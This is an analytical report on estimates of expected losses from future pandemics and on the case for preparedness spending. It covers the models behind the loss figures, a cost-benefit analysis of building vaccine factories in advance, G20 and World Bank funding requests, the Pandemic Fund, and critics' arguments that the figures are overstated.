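The published annual losses are $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost output and $81 billion from lost schooling. As constant yearly sums, they stand for a stream of losses that starts at about $427 billion and grows by 1.6% a year. Discounted at 4%, that stream is worth:

$427 billion ÷ (0.04 − 0.016) = $17.8 trillion

Taking 4% of that gives the $712 billion. The method is legitimate, but Fan and colleagues' $570 billion is a loss for a single year and excludes growth, so the comparable figure from the new estimate is $427 billion. This is lower even though the new estimate covers all pathogens, not just influenza, and includes schooling. It would be lower still if the new estimate didn't value the average death at $1.3 million, about twice the roughly $680,000 in Fan and colleagues' estimate.

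The paper's estimates range from about $350 billion to $2.1 trillion a year. The low estimate assumes that pandemics are half as frequent. The high estimate results from a 2% discount rate rather than a different assumption about pandemics. That rate multiplies the same first-year loss by 5 (0.02 ÷ 0.004) instead of 1.67. As the discount rate approaches the growth rate of 1.6%, the annual figure rises without limit.

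Halving the frequency, halving the cap and using a value of a statistical life of $1 million would together reduce Glennerster and colleagues' estimate to about $210 billion. They consider each of these changes plausible. They describe their estimate as robust because no single change takes it below $356 billion, but they change only one assumption at a time.

### A simulation with ten times the deaths

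Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. They published this figure in a 2023 working paper, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, and again under the same title in a 2025 volume of the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities* series. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the deaths and new coronaviruses for 890,000. Viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola add only 26,000, most of them in Africa.

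Their method comes from insurers, which simulate thousands of hurricanes because the historical record contains too few. The computer draws the properties of a new virus from probability distributions: how contagious it is, what share of patients it kills, and where it first infects a person. It then simulates the virus's daily spread through local populations connected by commuting and air travel, including government responses and, in some runs, vaccines. The modellers simulate next year 100,000 times in this way and average the deaths.

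Half of the simulated outbreaks are tiny, with about 120 deaths on average. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all simulated deaths. The simulation gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, or 66% over 25 years.

Madhav and colleagues also put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which they count as 6.5 million deaths, at 2% to 3%. That looks inconsistent with their 4.2% for 10 million deaths, because a deadlier pandemic should be less likely. They built two catalogues of simulated events, one with all direct deaths and one with only the deaths that health authorities would have reported, which likely explains the difference. The 6.5 million is a count of reported deaths, so the 2% to 3% probably comes from the second catalogue and the 2.5 million deaths a year from the first.

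The uncertainty around the 2.5 million average is large, but Madhav and colleagues give no confidence interval for it because a narrow one would convey false precision. Their intervals for individual event sizes reflect only random variation among simulated years. They regard the average as a lower bound, since it leaves out bacteria, mosquito-borne diseases, unknown pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Outsiders can't rerun the model because much of the data and code is proprietary. Six of the seven authors work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company whose biosecurity unit ran the simulations.

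### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Differences in coverage can't explain the gap, because the estimate with the broadest coverage is the lowest. The curve from Marani and colleagues covers epidemics of every kind and yields 240,000 deaths a year, while the simulation covers a few virus families and yields 2.5 million. Fan and colleagues estimate 720,000 for influenza alone.

The cap doesn't explain it either. Without the cap, the published mortality loss implies about 590,000 deaths a year, still less than a quarter of the simulated toll. The two models disagree most about pandemics that are severe but well short of the worst case:

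| Return time | Deaths in one year, curve fitted to past epidemics (millions) | Deaths over the whole pandemic, simulation (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 50 years | 0.9 | 35 |
| 100 years | 2.4 | 68 |
| 200 years | 6.4 | 110 |
| 500 years | 23 | 170 |
| 1,000 years | 62 | 220 |

The middle column is calculated by applying the published parameters to the 2021 world population. At a return time of 50 years the simulated pandemic is about forty times as deadly, and at 1,000 years it is less than four times as deadly.

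Part of the gap may come from how the estimates count deaths. The simulation counts them until transmission stops. Glennerster and colleagues count one year of deaths for each epidemic that arrives, although their severity figure is a pandemic's total toll divided by its length. This is correct if the seven epidemic years in the recent data are years in which an epidemic was under way, because a three-year pandemic then counts three times. If they are years in which an epidemic began, the method leaves out the second and third years of a pandemic like COVID-19, and the true figure could be up to three times higher, around 700,000 deaths a year, which is close to Fan and colleagues' estimate.

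The rest comes from the simulation's inputs, described in the technical annex in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the World Bank volume that contains the chapter. In the simulation, an influenza pandemic occurs about every 30 years on average, close to the historical rate, and a SARS-like virus appears about every nine years. To produce 1.6 million deaths a year, the influenza pandemics would have to kill roughly 48 million people each. Fan and colleagues list seven influenza pandemics since 1700, and six of them had death rates that would mean 2 to 6 million deaths today.

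The simulated influenza is so deadly partly because it spreads widely and little stops it. In most runs each early case infects about two other people, which in the simplest epidemic model is enough to infect 80% of the population. Sharma's annex assumes that distancing and similar measures reduce the spread of influenza by only 3% to 10%, and a 10% reduction still leaves 73% infected. Vaccine arrives after 180 days at the earliest, and in some runs it never arrives. In 2020 governments and frightened citizens did much more than this to limit the spread of disease. Madhav and colleagues concede that an extreme pandemic might provoke a much stronger response than they model, but say it might instead cause social collapse and many more deaths.

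The annex's text lists the timing of interventions and of vaccines among the strongest influences on the size of an outbreak, but its sensitivity test does not support this. In the test, contagiousness has a correlation of 0.41 with total infections, while the correlations for the timing of interventions (0.002) and the start date of vaccination (−0.05) are not distinguishable from zero. If these figures are right, acting sooner makes almost no difference in the model, and a cost-benefit analysis based on it would find little value in early warning.

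The historical record provides a rough check on both models. The simulation implies that a pandemic kills more than 10 of every 10,000 people about once in 22 years, which would mean five or six since 1900. There have been two respiratory pandemics that severe, the 1918 flu and COVID-19. Modellers can reasonably argue that air travel and closer contact with wild animals have raised the risk, and that a short record tends to miss the worst events. But medicine has also improved since 1918, which would lower the death toll.

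Applying average past death rates to today's population gives another benchmark. The average since 1900, counting only the 1918 flu and COVID-19, is between 0.9 and 1.8 million deaths a year. The average since 1700, which also counts the six milder influenza pandemics, is 0.4 to 0.8 million. These averages are not forecasts, and the first covers a short period that includes two disasters. The published models' estimates of 240,000 and 2.5 million deaths a year fall below and above both ranges, respectively. An expected toll of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million a year fits the record better than either estimate.

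The choice greatly changes the estimated loss. At $1.3 million per death, 2.5 million deaths a year come to $3.3 trillion, more than 3% of world output, not counting lost output or schooling. The comparable first-year figure from Glennerster and colleagues is $311 billion.

Official documents have not resolved the difference. In a World Bank volume to which the simulation team also contributed, Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite the 2.5 million deaths and repeat the $712 billion without re-estimating it. They don't give the number of deaths behind the dollar figure, so a reader could easily assume both figures describe the same risk. A G20 panel's 2025 report also cites both side by side.

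### What spare vaccine capacity would be worth

The case for spending on the programme that Glennerster and colleagues evaluate mostly does not depend on the exact size of the loss, so a disagreement this large is not a serious problem for it.

They propose building enough capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, or about three for every person in the world. So much is needed partly because governments would have to assign factories to candidate vaccines before trials showed which of them worked. The model assumes that 30% of the capacity is already making a successful vaccine at the time of approval. Another 40% can switch to one, after two months for mRNA vaccines and six months for other types, and the remaining 30% is unusable. The other reason is the target of vaccinating 70% of the world in six months, which takes twice the annual capacity needed to do it in a year.

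A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines, at $1.50 per annual course, and the rest is for other types, at $3, for a total of $60 billion. Replacing the 8% of capacity that wears out each year costs about $5 billion annually. Governments that wait for the pandemic could still build factories quickly, but the model limits them to 4.5 billion annual courses, at rising prices. If they build early, the vaccination campaign reaches its target about seven months sooner.

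| Present value, next significant pandemic ($bn) | Build in advance | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Cost, net of rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The cost of $50 billion is less than the $60 billion that governments would pay at the start, because the model assumes they recover 70% of their spending by renting the factories to drug companies between pandemics. That is optimistic for such a huge addition to the industry, and the paper's summary of its sensitivity tests gives no result for the case with no rental income. Calculated from the paper's equations, the programme's cost in that case would be about $150 billion in present value, and its gain over waiting would fall from $504 billion to around $400 billion.

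Other assumptions could be far off without changing the conclusion. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting would become the better choice only if pandemics were twenty times rarer than in their baseline, or if the share of harm that vaccines can relieve fell from 50% to 3%. The lost output and schooling would justify the programme even if deaths were given no monetary value. These tests again change one assumption at a time, so they don't show what happens if several are wrong together. If the true death toll is closer to the simulation's, the case for building is stronger and the best size for the programme is probably larger. Even on the baseline figures, spending $113 billion up front would raise the gain to $705 billion.

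The model's least secure assumption is how much harm vaccination prevents. It assumes that vaccinating the most vulnerable 13% of people removes 40% of the harm that vaccines can relieve, and that vaccinating 70% removes all of it because the epidemic ends. But as Glennerster, Che and colleagues acknowledge, COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded and health officials gave up hope of herd immunity, though the vaccines still prevented over 14 million deaths in their first year. The baseline allows for vaccines underperforming by assuming that they can relieve only half of a pandemic's harm. If they can relieve only 30%, the gain over waiting is $288 billion.

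Glennerster, Che and colleagues also estimate a cost of $4,000 per year of life saved, a measure more familiar to health ministries. That is about a third of world income per head, which counts as highly cost-effective by the usual standards. Their chapter describes the capacity as 24 billion doses, but the original paper costs it as 24 billion courses of two doses each, so anyone budgeting from the chapter would need to confirm which figure applies.

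Drug companies have little reason to build this capacity themselves. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course a year in early 2021 was worth about $5,800 to society. The last pandemic also left too few factories. World production of mRNA vaccine peaked at 580 million doses a month, and at that rate it would take more than a year and a half to cover 70% of the world. By 2022, manufacturers were reportedly closing some of that capacity.

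A worldwide programme also encourages free riding. A country that builds early leaves more of the emergency supply for everyone else, so each government would prefer that others paid. But a country could still gain by investing alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone built enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of its people in six months, it would gain $61 billion over waiting, or $183 per person. They estimate that Brazil acting alone would gain $15 billion. In proportion to population, the American share of the initial investment would be about $2.5 billion. For the $61 billion estimate, they value American deaths at the world average of $1.3 million. If they used the same source's US figure of $7.2 million and kept the death rate the same, the gain would be several times larger.

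## What the World Bank and G20 panels asked for, and what was paid

In 2021, a G20 panel asked governments for $15 billion a year in new international money for pandemic preparedness, two thirds of it to go through a new fund. Governments created the fund but put little money into it. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) reports that the fund awarded $885 million in grants in its first three years, about 3% of what the panel had wanted it to raise in that time.

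Most official requests since 2021 estimate what it would cost to meet preparedness needs. They often reuse one another's prices and give little attention to how much of the expected loss the money would avert.

### The 2021 panel's $15 billion a year

In January 2021 the G20 convened a High Level Independent Panel, made up mainly of economic and financial experts. In its June report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the panel's main request was for $75 billion of international money over five years, on top of existing aid. The panel also wanted low- and middle-income countries to raise their own public spending on health by about 1% of GDP.

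The panel's staff estimated these needs by combining the costings in a 2020 WHO report on gaps in preparedness and a 2021 report by the consultancy McKinsey. The table shows the additional public spending over five years, in billions of dollars.

| Category | Using WHO's inputs | Using McKinsey's inputs | Panel's total | International share of panel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and detection | 53 | 94 | 74 | 26 |
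| Health systems | 60 | 66 | 63 | 19 |
| Supply of vaccines, treatments and tests | 19 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 131 | 194 | 171 | 78 |

For surveillance and health systems, the panel's totals lie midway between WHO's and McKinsey's figures. For vaccines, treatments and tests, the panel used McKinsey's higher figure. The international request would have been $58 billion using only WHO's inputs and $87 billion using only McKinsey's.

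Several other choices affected the result. The panel assumed that donors would pay the full cost of global functions, 88% of the cost in low-income countries and 24% in middle-income countries. It scheduled 60% of ten years' spending in the first five to make up for past neglect. An even schedule would have cut the five-year figure by a sixth. The panel also left out general improvements to health systems, which would have added $89 billion to the international total, and measures against drug-resistant infections, at about $9 billion a year. It called $15 billion a year the "absolute minimum", but a different definition of preparedness could easily have doubled that figure.

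The G20 High Level Independent Panel was most cautious about vaccine factories, where it had the best economic evidence. One of its members, Michael Kremer, belonged to a group of economists and statisticians that recommended spending $60 billion up front on vaccine production capacity and supplies, about the same as the programme that Glennerster and colleagues later evaluated. The group estimated that in a pandemic this would bring $1.6 trillion more in benefits than making no further investment in advance. The panel allowed $34 billion over five years for vaccines, treatments and tests together, including research. It acknowledged that a larger investment would earn far higher returns.

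The panel compared the spending with the cost of a pandemic only after it had totalled the spending. It estimated that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost government budgets 700 times the yearly international request, or 300 times the full request of $34 billion a year, which includes domestic spending. Both ratios imply a cost of about $10 trillion. In present value, the cost to budgets would be 25 times all preparedness spending until then if the next such pandemic came in 10 years, and 10 times if it came in 20. These last two ratios are consistent with a discount rate of about 4%.

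Those ratios compare the spending with the whole cost of a pandemic, as if preparedness would prevent all of it. In a footnote, the panel gave a more cautious estimate, in which preparedness halves both the chance of a pandemic and the cost of any that still occurs. That reduces the expected cost by 75%, and the ratios fall to 18 and 8. The footnote contains no evidence for either assumption.

Even in the cautious version, a pandemic is certain to occur within 20 years. With a 1% chance each year, the expected cost to budgets is about $100 billion a year. Saving 75% of that is worth roughly $77 billion, 2.3 times the $34 billion the panel wanted to spend. With a 3% chance, the ratio is nearly 7 to 1.

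However, the panel counted only the cost to government budgets and left out deaths and lost output. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate implies a total expected loss of about $427 billion in its first year, and the spending would break even if it averted 8% of that loss. The request could therefore be a good investment even if the 75% is far too high, but the panel did not show how much of the loss better laboratories and surveillance would avert.

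### The $31.1 billion estimate of 2022

Nine months later, G20 ministers received another cost estimate. WHO and the World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) puts the need at $31.1 billion a year, with $26.4 billion for countries and $4.7 billion for global and regional functions. It puts the gap in international financing at $10.5 billion.

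WHO and the Bank described their total as consistent with the G20 panel's. The agreement is weak confirmation because they started from the panel's costing and McKinsey's, removed some items and updated others. They also left out high-income countries. Without those countries' $15 billion, the panel's five-year total is $156 billion, or $31.2 billion a year, almost exactly what WHO and the Bank estimated.

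The split between countries and global functions did change. The panel had put global functions at about $8 billion a year, mostly for the supply of vaccines, treatments and tests. The February draft of the World Bank and WHO's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture and financing needs* (2022) put the comparable item at $1.7 billion a year at the global level and another $2.0 billion within countries. The item with the strongest cost-benefit case had shrunk again, although the categories don't match perfectly and other organisations had begun raising money for vaccines in the meantime.

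The largest item in the final version is disease surveillance within countries, at $12.2 billion a year. The draft allotted $10.4 billion to surveillance and correspondingly more to public health measures and community engagement. The national total was $26.4 billion in both versions, so it is probably more reliable than its parts.

To estimate the funding gap, the World Bank and WHO assumed that governments would spend 3% of their health budgets on preparedness. Donors would then cover all of the remaining need in low-income countries, 60% in lower-middle-income countries and 20% in upper-middle-income countries. That left $7.0 billion a year for donors to pay at country level. The available data suggested that governments spent between 1% and 3%, so the estimate uses the top of that range. At 1%, the gap is $9.3 billion. For global functions, the World Bank and WHO assumed that existing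 institutions could cover a quarter of the need, leaving $3.5 billion.

The published $7.0 billion does not follow from these steps. At the 3% rate, low- and lower-middle-income countries together would spend $3.7 billion of their own money, nearly all of it in the lower-middle-income group. Subtracting that from their needs and then applying the donors' shares gives a gap of about $8.5 billion. Subtracting the whole $3.7 billion from the donors' share instead, as if each dollar of domestic spending replaced a dollar of aid, gives a gap close to the published figure. Following the stated steps would raise the total gap from $10.5 billion to about $12 billion.

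Independent estimates give some support for the general size of the need. WHO and the World Bank cite a review of ten costing studies, and those that covered the full range of capacities put the cost at $3 to $5 per person a year. National plans give similar figures of $2.95 per person in Nigeria, $3.01 in Cameroon and $4.35 in Kenya. Nearly all of this is recurrent spending on staff and operations, so countries have to keep funding preparedness after any initial grant. One-off costs come to less than 20 cents per person in each of the three countries.

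The 2022 paper is a costing, and it bases its economic argument mainly on the scale of past losses. In its key messages, WHO and the Bank claimed that modest investments would drastically reduce the cost of a pandemic, but they gave no percentage.

### The One Health report and its 86% return

The G20 panel had left most spending on animal health out of its costing. The World Bank returned to the subject in October 2022 with a report on One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. *Prevent rather than fight the next pandemic with a One Health approach* (2022), the statement launching the report, reports that outbreaks of emerging diseases have increased by 6.7% a year since 1980. It also attributes more than a billion infections and a million deaths a year to contact between animals and people. Pandemics are rare, so most of these infections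 and deaths must come from familiar diseases, and some of the benefits of One Health spending would therefore arrive every year.

The World Bank's *Putting Pandemics Behind Us* (2022) estimates that the approach would cost $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year, as reported in Down To Earth's *Report finds cost of prevention a third of fighting off pandemic*. That is at least three times the $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion the Bank estimated for its 2012 programme.

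The "third" in that headline probably means that the One Health cost is a third of the $31.1 billion a year that WHO and the World Bank had estimated for preparedness a few months earlier, since a third of that is $10.4 billion. If so, the headline compares two estimates of the cost of preparedness, not the cost of preventing a pandemic with the cost of having one. COVID-19 cost far more than $31 billion a year.

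The report's best-known figure, a return of 86% a year, most likely comes from the Bank's 2012 analysis, which put the combined cost of severe pandemics and smaller outbreaks at $36.7 billion a year. If a programme costing $3.4 billion a year prevented all these losses, benefits would be 10.8 times costs, and the formula given earlier for the 2012 returns yields 85%. The 86% therefore seems to be the return on a programme that prevents every severe pandemic and smaller outbreak for less than a third of the new cost.

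With the 2022 costs and the same losses, the return would be 36% to 40% if the programme prevented all the losses and 15% to 18% if it prevented half. Those are still good returns, and a higher estimate of pandemic losses would raise them. But pairing the 86% return with the $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion is misleading, because the 86% was not calculated from those figures.

### The Pandemic Fund

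The 2021 panel proposed that $10 billion of the $15 billion a year it asked for go through a Global Health Threats Fund, held at the World Bank but governed separately. The remaining $5 billion would go to WHO and other existing bodies. The new fund would support surveillance, research and vaccine supply, and offer grants to encourage countries to spend more of their own money.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's plan called for governments to agree in advance on how much each would contribute. The panel had seen the ACT Accelerator, which had no such agreement, run badly short of money during COVID-19. It warned of a "waiting game" in which each government delays because it expects others to pay.

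In 2022, WHO and the World Bank gave the G20 three options: more money for existing institutions, a pooled fund that would work through them, or a new agency. The G20 chose the pooled fund, and the Pandemic Fund began at the World Bank that September. Governments did not adopt fixed contributions, so the fund depends on voluntary donations, mostly from aid budgets, a dependence the panel had tried to avoid.

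According to the G20 High Level Independent Panel, 28 governments and foundations had pledged about $3 billion by July 2025 and had signed contribution agreements for a little over $2 billion. The fund would have raised $30 billion in its first three years at the rate the panel wanted. The United States accounted for about a third of the money, and it has since announced deep cuts to its global health spending.

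The $885 million in grants came from two funding rounds, and the panel expected a third before the end of 2025. The grants pay mainly for surveillance, laboratories and training, in 47 projects across 75 countries. In the two rounds, 140 countries asked for roughly $7 billion, about eight times what the fund had to offer.

The Pandemic Fund's grants are small even compared with earlier aid. The World Bank and WHO estimated that donors spent $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year on core preparedness before COVID-19, out of about $40 billion in total health aid. The grants average about $300 million a year, so they would have increased that spending by about 30% to 60% if donors had cut nothing else.

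The panel credits the fund with a further $6 billion from development banks, other funders and the recipient countries, about $7 for each dollar of grants. Some of this co-financing would probably have gone to the same purposes anyway. Even if all of it were new, grants and co-financing together would come to about $2.3 billion a year, a small part of the $31.1 billion that WHO and the Bank had estimated was needed.

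In *Financing for future pandemics* (2023), University of Leeds researchers considered it unlikely that countries would meet preparedness targets within five years, even with the best-case level of funding. They also noted that donors prefer to work through bodies outside the United Nations system, where donors have more oversight and influence.

### The aid cuts of 2025

Aid cuts matter most in the poorest countries. The G20 High Level Independent Panel reported that external sources paid for 78% of spending on pandemic preparedness and response in low-income countries in 2022. COVID-19 aid was unusually high that year, but those governments were probably spending little themselves. P4H, a health-financing network, said the withdrawal of major donors in 2025, particularly the United States, showed how fragile an aid-dependent model is.

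Loans have not filled the gap. The IMF has a lending facility that offers cheap long-term finance for climate measures and pandemic preparedness. The Independent Panel, a separate body that reviewed the COVID-19 response in 2021, noted in *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) that none of the facility's awards had included pandemic provisions. The 2021 G20 panel had expected countries to be reluctant to borrow for preparedness. A preparedness loan reduces what a country can borrow for schools or roads, and much of the benefit goes to other countries.

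International organisations made more progress on rules than on money. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement and amended the International Health Regulations, which set out what countries must do to detect and report outbreaks. The G20 set up a task force of finance and health ministries in 2021. The G20 panel said the task force had improved coordination but concluded that political interest in preparedness was fading.

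### What the panel asked for in November 2025

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, reconvened the panel in 2025. The panel kept its request for international money and added benchmarks for national and defence budgets.

| Source of money | 2021 report | 2025 report | Yearly amount in 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| International financing | $15 billion a year | $15 billion a year | $15 billion |
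| Each country's spending | Low- and middle-income countries to add about 1% of GDP to health spending | 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP on preparedness and response | $110–220 billion, including the $15 billion |
| Defence and security budgets | No benchmark | 0.5% to 1% in G20 and other high- and upper-middle-income countries | $12–25 billion |

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's $15 billion figure was the same in 2025 as in 2021, but it now has to cover more. In 2021 the panel excluded the cost of responding to a pandemic. In 2025 it wanted part of the money kept for buying and delivering vaccines, tests and treatments once an outbreak begins, though it acknowledged that no one had properly costed this emergency finance. Inflation since 2021 has also reduced what $15 billion can buy.

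The panel also did not raise its $15 billion request when estimates of the risk rose, because it had derived the figure from a list of needs. In 2021 it cited a forecast by Metabiota, a company that models epidemics, of 4 million deaths over a decade from influenza, coronaviruses and viral haemorrhagic fevers. In 2025 it cited Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, about six times the annual rate in the earlier forecast.

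The GDP benchmark draws on an analysis of national health accounts that the OECD produced for the G20 with WHO and the World Bank. By that analysis, the world spent $113 billion on pandemic preparedness and response in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022. The panel reasoned that the world had spent a little over $100 billion a year before COVID-19 and had still been largely unprepared, so it set the minimum at 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, or $110 billion to $220 billion.

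This benchmark is based on past spending and is not very demanding for the world as a whole. Its lower end is slightly below what the world spent in 2016, and its upper end is below what it spent in 2022. The panel's own reasoning suggests that the lower end is too low, since spending at roughly that level left the world unprepared. The panel also conceded that the underlying analysis does not predict how much countries will need to spend.

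The benchmark would affect some countries more than others. High-income countries spent $122 per person in 2022, enough to meet even the 0.2% benchmark unless average income is above $61,000. Lower-middle-income countries spent $2.60 per person and low-income countries $3.50, most of it from donors.

For the poorest countries, the benchmark falls well short of the estimated need. At the average income of $780 that Fan and colleagues used for low-income countries, 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP is $0.78 to $1.56 per person a year. The costing studies that WHO and the World Bank relied on put the need at $3 to $5. A low-income country could meet the panel's benchmark and still need donors to pay for about half or more of its preparedness.

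The 2025 appendix places the 0.1% to 0.2% beside the 1% of GDP in the 2021 report, but the 1% was an increase in health spending as a whole, of which preparedness was one part. The lower figure is therefore not necessarily a cut.

The panel justified the new defence benchmark partly by where money is available. Aid budgets are shrinking while defence budgets grow, and NATO members have endorsed a target of 5% of GDP for defence and security. A country that reached that target would spend 0.025% to 0.05% of GDP under the benchmark. The panel also argued that biological threats are a security problem, because gene editing, DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence have made it easier to engineer pathogens. The money would go to biosecurity, surveillance and the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic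 threat. The appendix does not itemise what the $12 billion to $25 billion would buy.

The 2025 report does not estimate what share of pandemic losses this spending would avert. The G20 High Level Independent Panel cited the expected loss of over $700 billion a year and concluded that returns would be high. High returns are plausible for some of the spending, and the work on vaccine capacity supports this. But the panel recognised that governments and researchers have an "incomplete understanding" of how much particular investments reduce pandemic risk. A finance ministry therefore can't use the benchmarks to decide whether to spend another billion dollars, or whether to spend it on laboratories or vaccine factories.

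The panel that produced the report included Rachel Glennerster, whose team made the $700 billion estimate the report draws on. The panel also recommended more money for the Pandemic Fund, whose executive head served in the panel's working group on preparedness finance. All members served in an individual capacity, and such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the panel was not a disinterested judge of the fund or the loss estimates.

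The panel's secretariat has come from organisations in the same field. In 2021 the US National Academy of Medicine and the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, provided the secretariat, and two think tanks, Bruegel and the Center for Global Development, supplied the project team. In 2025 the secretariat's staff came from the US National Academies and Brown University. The appendix lists these staff and their employers but not who paid for the work.

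The panel timed its 2025 recommendations for the United Nations high-level meeting on pandemics planned for 2026. It wanted every government to arrive with a costed national plan and announce new money, such as a fixed share of health taxes or transport fees. It also asked the World Bank to give the Pandemic Fund a standing allocation from the Bank's own resources, which would make the fund less dependent on donors' aid budgets. It called on the G20 to start publishing each country's preparedness spending every year, as NATO does for defence spending.

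## The case that losses and returns are overstated

The most detailed criticism of the official figures comes from REPPARE (Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda), a research project at the University of Leeds. Its four members argue that official bodies exaggerate pandemic losses, reuse one another's cost estimates, ignore what else the money could do, and have little evidence that preparedness works. The last argument is the most serious, because a programme that averts no losses has no value, however large those losses are.

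The Brownstone Institute, a US organisation known for opposing COVID-19 lockdowns, funded REPPARE. This is most relevant to REPPARE's claims about lockdowns and vaccines. For example, *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* (Brown, Bell and colleagues, 2024) claims that social restrictions had very little effect on the spread of COVID-19, citing an article on Brownstone's website. Most of REPPARE's other arguments use published figures that anyone can check.

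### Outbreaks and deaths

Official reports often justify preparedness by saying that outbreaks are becoming more frequent. The World Bank's figure of 6.7% growth a year since 1980 would mean about fifteen times as many outbreaks in 2022 as in 1980. REPPARE attributes much of the increase to better detection. PCR tests, which identify a pathogen from its genetic material, date from 1983, and gene sequencing and rapid field tests came into wide use later. Without these tools, doctors in a poor country would probably have attributed a few hundred deaths from a new virus to a familiar disease.

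*Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a response to the G20 panel's 2025 report, cites maps showing that technologically advanced countries recorded the most outbreaks in 1980. North America was surely not more prone to outbreaks than sub-Saharan Africa, so the maps mostly show where the laboratories were. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) also cites two studies that found fewer outbreaks after about 2010.

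REPPARE is probably right about detection, but this barely changes the loss estimates. Glennerster and colleagues reached their $712 billion estimate without assuming that outbreaks are increasing, and they based the frequency of outbreaks on an unusually quiet 20 years. The objection mainly weakens the G20 panel's claim that the risk is accelerating.

REPPARE's other argument about risk is that natural outbreaks have killed few people for decades. Von Agris and colleagues estimate that these outbreaks killed an average of 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, scaled to today's population. Malaria kills over 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis about 1.2 million. In one study they discuss, 72 outbreaks of viruses other than influenza killed 17,232 people between 1963 and 2019, and Ebola and Marburg viruses caused 15,771 of those deaths.

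The average of 19,000 deaths a year is a poor forecast. Over fifty years it adds up to less than a million deaths, but von Agris and colleagues themselves say that the influenza pandemic of 1968–69 killed just over a million, when the world had less than half its current population. The average must therefore leave out that pandemic, and it also excludes the similar one of 1957–58 and COVID-19. Adding all three, scaled to today's population, and assuming 19,000 deaths a year from everything else, gives an average since 1945 of 180,000 to 370,000 deaths a year. The lower figure uses the 7.5 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported to WHO, and the higher uses WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths.

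Glennerster and colleagues' estimate implies 240,000 deaths a year, which is within that range. The record since antibiotics came into wide use is therefore consistent with their estimate, but it depends heavily on COVID-19, without which the average falls to about 90,000 deaths a year.

REPPARE hesitates to count COVID-19 because the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. The origin hardly matters for estimating losses, since a pandemic that began in a laboratory would also kill people, but it matters more for choosing what to buy. Monitoring farms and wildlife would not prevent a laboratory leak, while vaccine factories would be useful whatever the source.

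The critics' case is stronger for the deadliest pandemics. Marani and colleagues fitted their severity curve to epidemics before 1945, because vaccines and modern treatments may have made later ones milder. Many of the people who died in 1918 had secondary bacterial infections, which antibiotics can now treat. Glennerster and colleagues nevertheless took their cap on severity directly from the 1918 death toll. Fan and colleagues' 2016 estimate is less open to this criticism, because they put deaths from a modern repeat of 1918 at 21 to 33 million, whereas 1918 death rates would mean 80 to 200 million today.

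The simulation by Madhav and colleagues is more open to criticism. As REPPARE points out, its average of 26,000 deaths a year from viral haemorrhagic fevers is more than any confirmed outbreak of those diseases has killed. The largest so far, the West African Ebola epidemic, killed about 11,300 people in total. The recorded average for Ebola and Marburg is under 300 deaths a year. Rare, enormous outbreaks could raise the simulated average above the recorded one, and haemorrhagic fevers account for only 1% of the simulation's 2.5 million deaths a year, but a gap this large is still a reason to doubt the model's other averages.

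The simulation covers only viruses, however, so Von Agris and colleagues are mistaken in saying that bacterial epidemics such as medieval plague account for most of the 2.5 million.

### Older victims and the cost of lockdowns

Glennerster and colleagues value every death at $1.3 million, whatever the person's age. Von Agris and colleagues object that in rich countries such as the United Kingdom, most people who died of COVID-19 were over 80 and had few years left. They add that people of that age cost society more than they produce. This second argument is irrelevant because the value of a statistical life doesn't measure economic output.

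The first argument has some merit. If the average death counted for only a third as much, the expected loss in the first year would fall from $427 billion to about $220 billion. A two-thirds cut in the value of a death is probably too large for the worst pandemics, since many of those who died in 1918 were young.

The critics also argue that governments themselves caused much of the economic damage in 2020. The 1918 pandemic was much deadlier but did less economic damage, and most people who weren't ill kept working. During COVID-19, schools closed for well over a year in Uganda, Bangladesh and the Philippines but stayed open in Burundi, Belarus and Tajikistan. Brown and colleagues accuse official bodies of counting the cost of these decisions as if the virus had made them unavoidable.

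That criticism of how the G20 panel described the losses is fair, but an estimate of future losses should include the effects of whatever governments and frightened citizens are likely to do, wise or not. People's own caution also reduces output, and it caused most of the loss in the World Bank's severe scenario of 2008. Von Agris and colleagues concede that "business as usual" may be unrealistic in a pandemic, and that countries with few restrictions still suffered from disrupted supply chains and the world recession.

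Lost output and schooling together make up only 27% of Glennerster and colleagues' estimate. Removing both would still leave an expected loss of $311 billion a year.

The criticism suggests that governments could avoid part of the $81 billion a year in lost schooling, at very little cost, by deciding in advance when schools should stay open.

### Shared costings and McKinsey's return

Brown and colleagues traced the official costings to the same few sources, chiefly a 2020 WHO report and an article by the consultancy McKinsey. When they asked WHO for the 2020 report, it replied that the report had been a "work-in-progress", had been replaced by the 2022 paper and was no longer public. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the panel's two main sources.

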